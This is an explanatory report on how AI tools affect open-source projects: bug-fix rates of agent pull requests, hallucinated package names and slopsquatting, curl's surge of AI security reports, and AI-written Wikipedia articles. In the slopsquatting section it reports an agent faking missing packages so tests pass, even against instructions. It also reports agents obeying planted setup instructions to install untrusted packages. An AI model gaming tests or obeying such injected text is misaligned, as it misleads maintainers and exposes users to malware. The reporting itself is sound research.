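The difference in bug fixes also depends on how researchers decide that a commit is a fix. Xia and Miller classified commits mainly by file type and the wording of commit messages, and used a language model for unclear cases. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab applied the same design to their own data, the result changed with the classification method.

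Takerngsaksiri and colleagues used a stricter definition, counting only later pull requests that repaired the specific change an earlier one had made. They checked the candidates with human reviewers and a language model. Within 30 days, 3.68% of 2,012 merged agent pull requests had needed such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human ones. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests. The relative difference is clear, but it amounts to only about one extra fix for every 75 merges. Some of it could also arise because agents make fixing easier, so developers may repair small faults they would once have left alone.

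For code written by agents, the same agent opened 69.6% of the fixes, though a person may have found the bug and told the agent to repair it. Sawada and colleagues found that people did about 83% of the later work on files created by AI. They counted every kind of later commit, including new features, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

Less review may lead to more work later. In Xia and Miller's data, each ten-point rise in the share of pull requests that a project merged without review was associated with a roughly 6% higher rate of later changes to agent code, relative to human code. But that rate includes all changes, not only repairs, and the result was barely statistically significant. The six project characteristics they tested explained only 6% of the variation between projects. Projects that skip reviews may also be careless in other ways, so the missing reviews may not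 be the cause.

### Does agent code cause more bugs than human code?

The strongest evidence that AI-written code doesn't introduce more bugs than people's code comes from Mazloomzadeh and colleagues, who compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number from people in popular Python projects. They counted commits that introduced a fault somebody later fixed. Agents' pull requests were about as likely as people's to introduce bugs, or less likely, and most of the differences were not significant.

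The researchers balanced the samples by project and period but not by task. Agents did a lot of documentation, dependency updates and testing, which gave them fewer chances to break the main program. The comparison is therefore reassuring about the work developers gave to agents, but it doesn't show that agents would do as well on everything people do. It also misses bugs that nobody has found yet.

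Most of these samples are old by the standards of coding agents. The pull requests that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues studied, and those in both survival studies by Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, date from summer 2025 or earlier, and models have improved greatly since. The survival data may contain an early sign of this improvement. Among pull requests merged from mid-May 2025 onwards, Devin's code changed at 0.61 times the rate of human code, although a different mix of projects or tasks could also explain that. Xia and Miller's data run until May 2026, but their main results combine a whole year of agents and models. Today's agents would probably make fewer errors than the 2025 agents did on the same tasks, but developers now give them harder ones.

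The human side of these comparisons is uncertain too, because some of the "human" code probably came from AI tools that left no trace. That would make the two groups look more alike than they are. People were also merging unreviewed code long before agents existed, so a project can't assume that its older code is sound.

Even if agents made mistakes no more often than people, faults could accumulate faster. Suppose three in every 100 changes to the calendar library need a later fix. If the project goes from merging 100 changes a year to 300, its maintainers will have nine faults a year to find and repair instead of three.

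## What are the risks when AI tools name and publish software packages?

Most projects contain a good deal of code that nobody on the project wrote or reviewed. It comes from dependencies, the outside packages that a project needs to run. Suppose the maintainer of the calendar library supports time zones by adding the name of a time-zone package to the file that lists the library's dependencies. From then on, anyone who installs the calendar library also gets the time-zone package, the packages it needs, the packages those need, and so on. *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised* (Bagmar and Saraf, 2026) cites research in which installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers.

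A package can run code on a developer's computer during installation or when a program loads it, and that code can often read passwords and keys stored there. In a pull request, the added package appears as just one new line. Attackers have long used typosquatting, which means registering misspellings of popular package names and waiting for someone to mistype one. AI tools are now another source of wrong names.

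### How often do models invent package names?

A language model generates package names token by token, like other text, and sometimes produces a plausible name that no package has. Usually this does no harm, because the installation fails with an error. But anyone can register an unused name on PyPI or npm, and if an attacker has published malware under that name, the installation succeeds and the malware runs. Security researchers call this attack slopsquatting.

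Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024), in *We Have a Package for You!*, presented at USENIX Security in 2025, measured how often AI models invent package names. They had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked the models' 2.23 million package recommendations against the packages listed on PyPI and npm in January 2024. About 440,000 of the recommendations, or 19.7%, were for packages that did not exist, with 205,474 different invented names among them. The rate was 5.2% for the three commercial models and 21.7% for the 13 open ones. The combined figure mostly reflects open models that were more than two years old by 2026, when Churchill's *Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* repeated it as if it described current models.

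Slopsquatting depends largely on models inventing the same package names repeatedly. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and reran each one ten times. The same name came back all ten times for 43% of the prompts and never came back for 39%. An attacker with access to the same model can therefore find out in advance which names other people are likely to get. A check for names spelled like those of real packages would miss most of them, since only 13.4% of the invented Python names were within two characters of a real one.

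Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026, two from Anthropic and one each from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist. The commercial models in the earlier study had about the same rate, but this time DeepSeek's open model did no worse than the others. The two studies collected names differently, so small differences between their results mean little.

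All five models invented 104 of the same package names, so an attacker who registered one of them could reach users of all five. Churilov first reported 127, partly because he had counted some correct code as wrong. For example, Python programmers install the PyYAML package but write "import yaml" to use it, and he had counted mismatches like this as invented names.

Churilov's models are older than the late-2026 ones that Desai and colleagues tested on prose, and he did not test agents that can look a name up before using it. Park tested coding agents in 2025 for the security company Trend Micro and reported in *Slopsquatting* that they invented about half as many names as models working alone. An agent with live web search did better still, but it also invented a few. The agents attempted only the ten tasks on which the models had done worst, so some of the improvement may be luck, because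 the models would probably have done better on those tasks at a second attempt.

An agent may also hide the error that would have revealed a wrong name. Matter (2026), in *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, gave agents projects that needed a package the agents could not obtain. SetupX, running the model Qwen3.5 Plus, wrote its own fake version of the package in all 16 runs, so the tests passed. When its instructions forbade this, it still did so in 15 of 24 runs. A simpler agent with a direct rule and a clear way to stop and report the problem did not do so in any of 16 runs. If an agent covers up an invented name like this, the name could stay in the project's dependency list until somebody registers it.

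### Has anyone exploited invented names?

The best-known cases are demonstrations. The researcher Bar Lanyado published an empty package under a name that models often invented. According to tianpan.co's *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists* (2026), the package was downloaded more than 30,000 times in three months, and a major technology company's open-source project included it in its installation instructions.

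In January 2026 Charlie Eriksen registered react-codeshift, an invented package name that blends two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands*, he traces the name to 47 AI-written instruction files for coding agents, which people had copied into 237 repositories, apparently without checking that the package existed. His empty package had about 74 downloads on the first day, which is normal because automated scanners download every new package, and then between one and four a day. Eriksen attributes the later downloads to agents following the instructions. He is probably right, but download counts don't show who installed a package.

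People also write instructions that refer to missing packages, and these unclaimed names are dangerous too. In *npx Confusion*, Eriksen describes following the documentation for MikroORM, a database tool, and finding that the package it told him to run did not exist. The News International's *AI coding agents can be tricked in under an hour, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers registered a name that a company's documentation already mentioned, and that a Fortune 500 company's coding agent contacted their server within the hour.

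Real attacks are harder to document. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names about six months after the models had produced them and found that people had registered 25, or about 1%. One of these packages had contained malware and two were empty. He did not inspect the other 22. His list of the names that all five models invented was accidentally public during those months, but people registered those names no more often than the rest. The comparison was too small to detect anything less than a roughly tenfold increase.

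At least 23 of the package names the models suggested had hosted malware in the past, though these may have been ordinary typosquats that the models happened to reproduce. A malware record doesn't prove an attack either. Churilov used the public database OSV, and OpenSourceMalware, a group that tracks malicious packages, attributes between 25% and 41% of the malicious packages added to OSV from October 2024 to January 2025 to researchers seeking bug bounties.

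Even when a package is certainly malicious, it may be unclear whether AI played a part in the attack. Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* presents unused-imports, a malicious npm package, as a name that AI invented in place of the real eslint-plugin-unused-imports. DZone's *Slopsquatting supply chain attack* says the attacker wanted to catch developers who confuse the two names. A person could easily forget the prefix, so the package would probably have found victims without AI. It still had about 233 downloads a week in early 2026, after npm had put it under a security hold.

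### Does AI write the packages themselves?

AI also makes it easy to produce a package. A well-meaning developer could have a coding agent write a new calendar library in an afternoon and put it on PyPI without anyone reading the code. Nobody knows how common this is. PyPI's count of new projects does not separate AI-written ones from the rest.

It is easier to show that someone published packages in bulk than that AI wrote them. In August 2026 an attacker put more than 700 malicious packages on npm within 48 hours, according to OpenSourceMalware's *Russian AI Slopsquatting Publishes 700+ Malicious NPM Packages*. Sonatype's *'Flooding Dropper' Campaign Hits npm With Nearly 850 Malicious Packages* later put the total at 846. The attacker published only a handful of packages from each of many throwaway accounts and varied the code slightly between packages. As a result, npm couldn't end the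 campaign by banning one account, and a scanner looking for exact copies of known malware could miss the variants.

OpenSourceMalware's report has "AI" in its title but says only that the names appear to be either AI-invented or randomly generated. Many combined a few recurring terms, such as "bnpl" ("buy now, pay later"), with other words, which a short script could do. Sonatype attributes the volume to automation and does not say that AI wrote the code.

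The evidence of AI authorship is somewhat better for PromptMink, a campaign by a group linked to North Korea. *幽靈依賴* (張, 2026, in Chinese) reports that researchers found AI-generated comments in the malicious code. These comments suggest that the attackers used a model for at least part of the work, but don't show how much. The attackers also worded their documentation so that AI tools would be more likely to recommend the packages. Amazon claims more broadly that generative AI is already changing what malicious packages look like, according to *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (Udinmwen, 2026).

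Registries can block some names before an attacker registers them. PyPI has a list of prohibited names, and it treats variants that differ only in hyphens, underscores or capitals as the same name. When Churilov sent PyPI an early list of more than 100 invented names, these rules left only 41 open to registration. npm often replaces malware with a harmless placeholder, which prevents anyone else from registering the name. npm was already scanning packages before release when the August campaign began, so some of those packages apparently passed the scan.

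### Attacks through trusted accounts

Stricter checks on new accounts might have slowed the August campaign, but some of the most serious attacks came through accounts people already trusted. In 2024 an attacker planted a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues (2026) note in *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* that the attacker had first spent a long time winning the maintainer's trust.

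Shai-Hulud is a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It steals a package publisher's credentials and uses them to add itself to that person's other packages. If another maintainer installs one of these, the worm can spread to her packages too. On 19 May 2026, attackers connected with it published 639 versions of 323 npm packages in one hour, according to TechRadar's *Mini Shai-Halud hackers publish over 600 compromised npm packages*. In August it returned through the maintainer of keyv, a storage library with more than 600 million downloads a month, and reached over 400 packages, as Elastic Security Labs' *Threat Command* reports. The infected versions came from established packages, so a limit on newcomers would not have stopped them. The worm could also spread without an AI model inventing a package name, because developers already had good reasons to install those packages.

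### Which defences help?

The simplest precaution, checking that a package exists before installing it, only catches invented names that nobody has registered, and installing those would fail anyway. In *Slopsquatting*, Schipper (2026) looked up four names that a recent paper had given as examples of AI inventions, and all four existed on PyPI. One was tabula, which a model may recommend for extracting tables from PDF files when the right package is tabula-py. The tabula package formats plain-text tables and had its last release in 2012.

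A package's history is more informative. Churchill describes an engineer whose coding agent recommended a malicious package under an invented name. The engineer stopped after seeing that the package's repository was a few days old and had almost no downloads. The account is second-hand, but the check was sensible. Attackers can prepare for such checks by publishing harmless versions first. 張 mentions a malicious package that was downloaded more than 10,000 times before anyone flagged it. Checking keyv's history would also have found nothing wrong.

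Busy developers and AI agents don't make such checks every time, but software can. Bagmar and Saraf tested nine combinations of coding tool and model on projects with misleading setup instructions. The agents nearly always caught obvious misspellings, but most followed instructions in the project's files to install packages from untrusted servers. A program that checked names, sources and versions before installation prevented most of the failures.

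Developers can also make models invent fewer package names. In *We Have a Package for You!*, further training on valid answers cut one model's rate of invented names from 16.1% to 2.7%, but it also halved the model's score on a coding test. Giving models a list of relevant real packages avoids that loss. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports that this reduced invented Python names from 24.7% to 11.5% across eight models.

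A lock file records the exact version of every package in a project, including indirect dependencies, and usually a fingerprint of each file. Later installations use the same files, so a malicious new release of keyv would not reach a project whose lock file specifies an older one. This protection lasts until someone updates the lock file. But if the lock file already contains a slopsquatted package, that package will be installed every time.

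Many tools can now wait a set number of days before adopting a new release. GitHub's update tool, Dependabot, has offered this since July 2025. Tanaka and colleagues found 135 early adopters among 1,462 popular projects that use Dependabot, and most chose seven days. PyPI deals with most malware reports within a day, so a week's wait should avoid most malware that somebody reports promptly. A week would not have been enough to avoid the xz backdoor, which went unnoticed for about five weeks. Waiting also offers less protection against slopsquatting, because an attacker can register a name months before a model recommends it.

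Lock files and delays both keep projects on older versions, which may have known flaws. Coding agents already tend to choose versions with known flaws slightly more often than people do. Bagmar and Saraf cite a study of 117,062 dependency changes in which 2.46% of agents' choices had a known vulnerability, compared with 1.64% of people's.

Signed publishing is meant to stop attackers from releasing packages with stolen passwords. In one version, trusted publishing, the registry accepts releases only from a particular automated build process, which receives a short-lived key for each release. But attackers can take over the build process. In May 2026 Shai-Hulud obtained publishing keys from a compromised build process, according to Phoenix Security's *Mini Shai-Hulud*. According to SafeDep's *Mini Shai-Hulud Strikes Again*, any GitHub user could start the release process for a package with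 671,000 monthly downloads by opening a pull request and commenting "npm publish". Without stealing a password, an attacker did so on 28 August and published ten malicious versions under the package's real name.

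## What changed when AI-written security reports became accurate?

AI-written security reports sent to the curl project became mostly accurate in 2026, and its maintainers had more work than before. In 2025 they had received a growing number of reports that AI had made up. Curl is a program and code library for sending data to and from servers, with perhaps 30 billion installations in phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. The project is the best-documented test of whether better AI models stop bad contributions from wasting maintainers' time.

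Most of the numbers below come from Daniel Stenberg, who founded curl and leads its development. They are his own counts, but the project publishes its security reports once it has dealt with them, so outsiders can check his figures.

### What does a security report demand of a project?

A vulnerability is a bug that an attacker could exploit, for example to steal a password. Until recently, people who thought they had found one in curl reported it privately through HackerOne, a website for such reports, so that attackers wouldn't hear of it before users had a fix. According to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), several members of a seven-person security team read the report, try to reproduce the problem and question the reporter, which takes from hours to days. Most reports do not describe a vulnerability.

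If a report describes a real flaw, the team agrees on a severity (low, medium, high or critical), writes a patch, and works out which change introduced the flaw and which versions contain it. It then writes an advisory for users and assigns the flaw a CVE, a number in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. About a week before the next release it warns the makers of open-source operating systems, and on release day it publishes everything.

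In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), Stenberg estimated that each report took three or four people between 30 minutes and three hours apiece, for a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work, even if the report was worthless. Stenberg works on curl full time, but some of his colleagues may have only three hours a week for it, which a single bad report can use up.

A maintainer who closes a pull request unread loses only whatever was useful in it, though if curl's maintainers ignore a report of a real security flaw, the flaw stays in billions of devices. No law obliges them to fix it, but Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) points out that the project's reputation depends on doing so, and that some maintainers sell support contracts that promise secure releases. Curl's maintainers can't dismiss minor flaws either, because if they refuse to assign a CVE to a real vulnerability, the reporter can appeal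 and another organization will assign one, as Stenberg explains in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026).

### The invented reports of 2025

In May 2025 someone reported a "novel exploit" in curl's handling of HTTP/3, a recent version of the protocol that carries web pages. The report included a demonstration, instructions for setting up a test, and output from a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs or crashes. But the function that supposedly contained the flaw did not exist, the crash never happened, and the debugger output was made up. Joe Brockmeier's *Open source security in spite of AI* (2026) describes a talk in which Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on the report because it looked credible. Searching the code for the function's name would have shown in seconds that it did not exist, but debugger output is normally good evidence of a crash.

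By early July 2025 the project was receiving about two reports a week. Only about 5% of that year's reports had proved to describe real vulnerabilities, compared with roughly one in six in earlier years. Stenberg classed about 20% of the reports as AI slop, but these alone can't explain the fall, because removing them all would have raised the share of genuine reports only to about 6%. He suspected that AI had also written some of the other bad reports, but he couldn't tell which.

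The project had paid for valid reports since 2019, with rewards of $500 to $10,000 depending on severity. By mid-2025 it had paid over $90,000 for 81 genuine vulnerabilities, so ending the programme meant giving up something that had worked. Before ending it, the maintainers asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but people stopped admitting to it after three or four reports. The maintainers also banned offenders, who could open new accounts the next day, and shamed them publicly, which helped a little.

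The programme ended on 31 January 2026, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026). Stenberg had warned months earlier that ending it might not be enough, since many people who sent bad reports sincerely believed they were helping. In early February he said the change did not seem to have made much difference.

### What happened in spring 2026?

The project had moved from HackerOne to GitHub when it ended the bounty, but it found GitHub a poor substitute and went back in March. In *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), published that April, Stenberg wrote that reports since then had been arriving at about double the 2025 rate and that the share confirmed as security problems had recovered to 15–16%, at least as high as in 2024. More of the remaining reports also described real bugs that were not security problems.

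An invented example shows why this made the team busier. Suppose a team spends four hours assessing each report and six more on each confirmed vulnerability. If the number of reports doubles from 20 to 40 and the confirmed rate rises from 5% to 15%, the team's workload grows from 86 hours to 196.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 20 | 40 |
| Confirmed vulnerabilities | 1 | 6 |
| Hours spent assessing reports | 80 | 160 |
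| Hours spent on confirmed vulnerabilities | 6 | 36 |
| Total hours | 86 | 196 |
| Hours per confirmed vulnerability | 86 | 33 |

The team now uses its time much better, spending 33 hours per vulnerability instead of 86. But the total hours it needs have more than doubled, so a team with 100 hours available would have kept up before but would now fall behind. The example leaves out ordinary bugs, which also need fixing. It also assumes that good reports take no longer to assess than bad ones, but Stenberg writes in his slides for *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026) that they do take longer.

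Checking a false report wastes time, but no further work is needed once it is found to be false. Better models or filters can save that time. When a report is true, someone still has to fix the flaw and warn users, and filtering out the report would only hide the flaw.

The reason the reports improved is less certain, but better AI tools are the most likely explanation, since they would account for both the volume and the quality. The bounty ended shortly before the improvement, which may have driven away people who were only after money, but removing a reward should not have doubled the number of reports. Other projects also saw the change. When Stenberg asked on the social network Mastodon, people from at least 27 of them, including Firefox, Python, Django and the Linux kernel, reported it. He called the poll unscientific, and people with overloaded projects had more reason to answer.

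Stenberg said in his February talk that AI tools had helped him find more than 100 bugs that other methods had missed. By October he believed that AI had played some part in every one of the hundreds of reports curl had recently received, while invented reports were "practically gone". Knowing that AI was involved in one of these reports no longer helps anyone judge whether it is right.

### More real flaws than the team could handle

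In one 24-hour period in May, the project received 18 security reports, as many as it used to get in two months, according to Stenberg's *Daniel's week* email of 18 May 2026. Later that month, in *The pressure* (2026), he described spending nearly all his working days on reports. He was already used to 50-hour weeks, but his wife had now told him for the first time that she was worried about his hours. The team could have left the reports unanswered, but its members felt responsible for software they had helped put on so many devices.

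The team took July off from vulnerability reports, except for those from paying customers. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) describes maintainers returning to queued pull requests and neglected parts of the code, which suggests what work the reports had displaced. *Daniel's week* of 20 June mentions that other projects took a break too, including libexpat, ImageMagick and OctoPrint. Stenberg knew of no harm to users, though he said it was too early to be sure. The backlog he had feared did not appear when the team began accepting reports again in August. The team received seven reports in the first week and confirmed one, according to *Daniel's week* of 8 August.

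On 15 September, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported the first high-severity flaw in curl since 2023. She had found it with the company's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities. Stenberg's *A UAF turned RCE* (2026) explains that a malicious server could interrupt a file upload in a way that left curl using memory it had already released. Data from the server could then end up in that memory, and curl could run it as code.

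Such an attack would have been very difficult, because the upload had to be about the right size and the memory had to be laid out in a particular way. An attempt would most likely have caused a crash. But decades of review and testing had missed the flaw, and an attacker with a similar tool might have found it first. Tong's report included everything needed to reproduce the problem. The team confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks, to 14 October. That release fixed 24 vulnerabilities, so many that Stenberg's *curl 8.23.0* (2026) did not list them individually.

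Within days of the release, about ten new reports were arriving every day. From 26 October the team therefore asked people to report low- and medium-severity flaws publicly on GitHub, and kept only the more serious ones private. Stenberg did not expect this to reduce the work per report, but he hoped outsiders would do some of it. Stenberg's *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026) invites anyone to comment on a report while the maintainers assess it, or to argue that their verdict is wrong. Attackers can also read the public reports, which gives them somewhat longer to exploit a flaw before users receive the fix. More than 90% of submissions in recent years were below high severity, so most of the work is now public.

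Pull requests written with AI were also increasing. Some came with long generated explanations, and Stenberg suspected that the senders did not understand their own changes. The team responded by limiting each contributor to two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they were written with AI, according to *Daniel's week* of 24 October.

### What did Anthropic's scanner find in November?

Because OSS Scanner had found the serious flaw, the maintainers signed curl up for regular scans. On 5 November they received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities, 44 low-severity and one medium. Each had a separate report and a way to reproduce the problem, and many had a suggested patch. Stenberg spread the reports over several days to soften the impact on the team, and gave the results in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026).

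The maintainers confirmed five of the 45 as vulnerabilities, all of low severity. They classified 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs at all. The last one described curl's correct code as the flaw, and its suggested fix would have introduced the vulnerability it warned about.

About 91% of the scanner's findings were real problems in the code, but only 11% were vulnerabilities. That 11% is below curl's average for 2026, while the 80% share of ordinary bugs is far above the average of about 43%. The comparison slightly understates the scanner's performance because the team had recently become stricter about what counts as a low-severity vulnerability, so some of the 36 bugs might have received a CVE in the spring.

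Whether a bug is a vulnerability depends on how people use the software, which is hard to work out from the code alone. Stenberg describes AI tools that combine curl's options in sequences no real program is likely to use, then report the odd result as a security problem. Most of the scanner's findings were also theoretical, in that no user had ever complained about them. Fixing them still improves curl, but users benefit much less than a reader might expect from the number 45.

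The backwards report is a good reason to keep checking each finding. After 41 sound findings, a maintainer could easily have trusted the scanner and merged the harmful patch. A few of the other patches were almost exactly what curl needed, an improvement on February, when Stenberg had said AI patches were never good. More often, somebody had to work through an overlong report and write the fix. Nearly two weeks after the email, eleven of the bugs were still open.

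Checking an AI scan's findings can cost far more than running the scan. Stenberg's slides quote an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, an engineer would need 1,780 hours to review them, which the company priced at $128,000. Contrast Security sells security products, so it has an interest in making such reviews look expensive, but half an hour per finding is short by curl's standards.

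Findings put less strain on maintainers when they aren't reported as vulnerabilities. In September another AI security company, Aisle, sent curl 160 problems that it labelled as ordinary bugs. The maintainers agreed that most were genuine and fixed the ones they chose, in any order and with no deadline, according to *Daniel's week* of 25 September. Many came with patches. One of Aisle's researchers, Joshua Rogers, had become the fourth most frequent author of changes to curl that year.

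### The same flaw, reported many times

Duplicate reports were also a problem for the Linux kernel's developers. In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained that different people were running the same AI tools on the same code and sending the same findings to the kernel's private security list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports...*. Because the list is private, researchers can't see whether someone else has already reported a flaw.

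Duplicates make the confirmed rate a poor measure of how useful reports are. If five people each accurately report the same flaw, users get only one fix, and somebody has to read five long reports to discover that they match. Keeping such flaws secret is also less useful, since an attacker with the same tool could probably find them too.

The kernel's new documentation on reporting bugs, which Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds* (2026) quotes, also says that most bugs sent to the security team are ordinary ones. Reporters mistake them for security bugs because they don't know which kinds of attack the kernel is meant to withstand. Torvalds asked people who find a bug with AI to read the documentation and write a patch, so that they add something to what the tool produced. This would move some of the work back to the reporter, though someone still has to review the patch.

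### Will the flaws run out?

Part of the surge in AI-assisted reports to curl is a backlog of old mistakes that the maintainers only have to fix once. Stenberg expects the reports to slow down eventually. Recent findings also tend to be less serious, as would be expected if the worst flaws were becoming scarce, but one in September was high-severity, so that trend may not be reliable.

New code brings new flaws, and better tools find old ones that earlier tools missed. In late August Stenberg reported that Anthropic's Mythos model and OpenAI's Codex Security could find nothing more in curl. A day later he had 29 reports from Aisle, six of which led to CVEs, according to Stanislav Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (2026). Fort was writing for Aisle, which had reason to advertise the result. Still, the episode is good evidence that a project can't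 scan its code with one tool and assume nobody else will find anything.

In May the curl team estimated that it might publish 55 CVEs in 2026. It had published 45 by mid-September, according to *Daniel's week* of 18 September. The October release added 24, and the 19 awaiting publication in early December would bring the total to 88.

More volunteers are also sending fixes for publicly reported bugs, according to *Daniel's week* of 21 November. By then, the project had merged code from over 200 people in 2026, more than in any earlier year. Many of the newcomers use AI, which Stenberg thinks gives them the help and confidence they need. Five of them had already had at least ten changes merged. He welcomes the newcomers, but he now spends more of his time on reviews because a person still approves every change.

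In the first week of December, Anthropic's scanner produced another 25 low-severity findings. *Daniel's week* of 5 December reports that the team put them aside until after its next release because it was busy preparing fixes for the flaws it had already confirmed.

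## How much AI-written text is in Wikipedia, and how do editors deal with it?

Unlike curl's maintainers, who receive the material they have to check, Wikipedia's editors have to find AI-written text before they can check it, because it usually goes straight into an article without a label. Nobody can count it directly, so estimates of how much there is depend on detectors.

### How many new pages are AI-written?

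For an early estimate in 2024, Creston Brooks and colleagues at Princeton ran two detectors on newly created articles, after setting each to flag 1% of articles from before ChatGPT. The detectors flagged over 5% of new English articles (the figure reported in Critical Playground's *Wikipedia vs. the Machines*) and smaller shares in German, French and Italian. Up to a fifth of the English flags could be false alarms, but detectors at the time also missed a good deal of AI text, and Brooks and colleagues presented their result as a lower bound.

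Estimates made with Pangram are much higher, putting the AI-written share of new articles and drafts at about 20% at the end of 2025 and 15–16% early in 2026. Drafts are pages their authors have not yet published as articles, and many never are, so these figures do not measure the AI-written share of published articles alone. The rise from 5% to 20% cannot be attributed entirely to greater chatbot use, because the later estimates used a better detector and included drafts. Pangram's maker sells detection and benefits if the problem looks large, though the detector very rarely flags human prose by mistake.

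New pages are also a small part of English Wikipedia, which has about seven million articles. If it gained 200,000 articles in a year and AI had written 20% of them, those 40,000 would make up less than 0.6% of the total. But an estimate based on new pages leaves out AI-written paragraphs added to old articles, and nobody has a good figure for those.

*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing in one in ten of 10,000 web pages sampled at random in July 2026. The share appears higher among Wikipedia's new pages, but a random sample of the web will include many pages from before chatbots existed. A fair comparison would use a random sample of all Wikipedia articles, where the share is probably far lower.

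Wikipedia articles can also cite AI-written sources. Next, a French technology news site, has identified about 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. According to LaLIST's *Sites d'infos générés par IA* (2026), Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. People may have written the sentences those references support, perhaps without realizing that the sites were AI-generated, so a detector that checks only the article's text would miss the problem.

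### Real sources that don't support the text

Most of the sources cited in AI-written articles exist. Often, though, they do not contain the information that they are cited for.

Suppose a chatbot writes that Britain adopted the Gregorian calendar in 1752 and cites a real history of the English calendar that ends with the Middle Ages. The claim is true and the book sounds relevant, but the book doesn't cover 1752, so the citation doesn't meet Wikipedia's verifiability policy.

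Volunteers at WikiProject AI Cleanup, a group that has searched Wikipedia for AI-written text since 2023, found a clear example in the article on *Estola albosignata*, a species of beetle. Its AI-written passages cited a German source and a French one. Both were real, but neither mentioned the beetle, according to Xataka On's *Wikipedia Is Filling Up So Much With AI-Generated Content*. 林 (2026), in *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源* (in Chinese), adds that the French source was about a different organism.

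An editor who only checked that the two publications existed would have passed the article. To find the fault, an editor had to obtain both and look for the beetle in them, and they were in two languages that many editors of English Wikipedia don't read. The beetle's name appeared in neither publication, so a text search would have been enough. If a source had mentioned the beetle but placed it in another country, the editor would have had to understand the passage.

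The volunteers kept the beetle article and corrected it. They deleted another article, on Leninist historiography, whose Russian and Hungarian sources looked legitimate but did not exist. People usually expect a chatbot to invent sources, and invented sources are much easier to catch.

Citations to sources that don't exist seem to be less common than citations to real sources that don't support the text. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* reports a check by Wiki Education, which supports university classes. The AI-text detector Pangram flagged 178 of 3,078 new articles written in its programmes since 2022, and staff then checked the flagged articles against their sources. Only 7% of them, or about 12, cited sources that did not exist. More than two-thirds failed verification, meaning that they contained claims that the cited sources did not support. In most of the flagged articles, nearly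 every cited sentence failed.

These results come from students and other newcomers, who may use chatbots differently from experienced editors. Wiki Education also did not run the same check on a comparable set of unflagged articles, so the figures don't show how much worse the AI-written ones were. People also misread sources or cite them from memory, but newcomers writing by hand are unlikely to get nearly every citation in an article wrong.

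Later evidence supports this but is less systematic. At a Wiki Education event in September 2026, Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, said that he could always find some way that flagged text failed the verifiability standard. A determined reader could probably find such a failure in a lot of human writing too. Sage Ross, Wiki Education's chief technology officer, said that current models can get facts right and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail to connect a particular claim to a particular source.

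This may happen because a model can write a sentence from what it learned in training and then look for a reference, whereas a careful editor starts with the source. Better models will write more sentences that are true, but the footnotes may still be wrong unless the model opens each source and checks the text against it.

### How an editor checks a suspicious article

*Signs of AI writing*, a list collected by the volunteers of WikiProject AI Cleanup, includes inflated importance, such as the claim that a calendar reform "marked a pivotal moment in the evolution of British timekeeping". According to the volunteers, a language model favours statistically likely wording, so it replaces unusual facts with praise that could apply to almost anyone. For example, the inventor of a train-coupling device becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry".

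The signs change as models change. The word "delve" was typical of 2023 and early 2024. By October 2026, the most common signs in new text included Markdown (the formatting code that chatbots use, which Wikipedia does not), AI-written summaries of edits, and disclaimers about which sources were available. The volunteers ask editors not to simply delete the telltale phrases, because the article may still have all its bad citations and the next editor will have less reason to check them.

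Many people write like this without AI, and editors' judgement is unreliable. In a study that the volunteers cite, experienced chatbot users recognized 90% of AI-written texts and wrongly identified 3.3% of human ones as AI-written. The project's *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* concludes that an expert who tags ten pages has probably accused one person falsely. As with a detector, the actual share of false accusations depends on how common AI text is among the pages she reads. About one in eight of her tags will be wrong if AI text makes up 20% of those pages, and about two in five if it makes up 5%.

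She therefore next checks the article's edit history, where Wikipedia keeps every version, to find out who added the sentence and when. If it was there before 2023, a chatbot almost certainly didn't write it. The volunteers note that this happens "startlingly often". The original version may also contain stronger evidence of chatbot use, such as a chatbot's remark to its user that somebody has since removed. Sometimes the history shows that several editors corrected one false statement after another without realizing that the errors had a common cause.

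Ellia Lebleu, a co-founder of the project, said in an interview published by IEEE Spectrum on 21 October 2026 that volunteers now check edit histories and citations as well as stock phrases, according to 林. An editor then looks up the cited sources. If a source doesn't exist, she removes both the citation and the text it was meant to support. If it exists, she has to compare it with the text.

One bad citation is a reason to check the same person's other edits, because a contributor who pasted one unchecked paragraph into the calendar article may have added 50 more elsewhere. The project advises editors to talk to the contributor first, explain the rules and, if they are unsure, ask about AI use. Editors can take cases too large for one person to a public noticeboard, where other volunteers can help.

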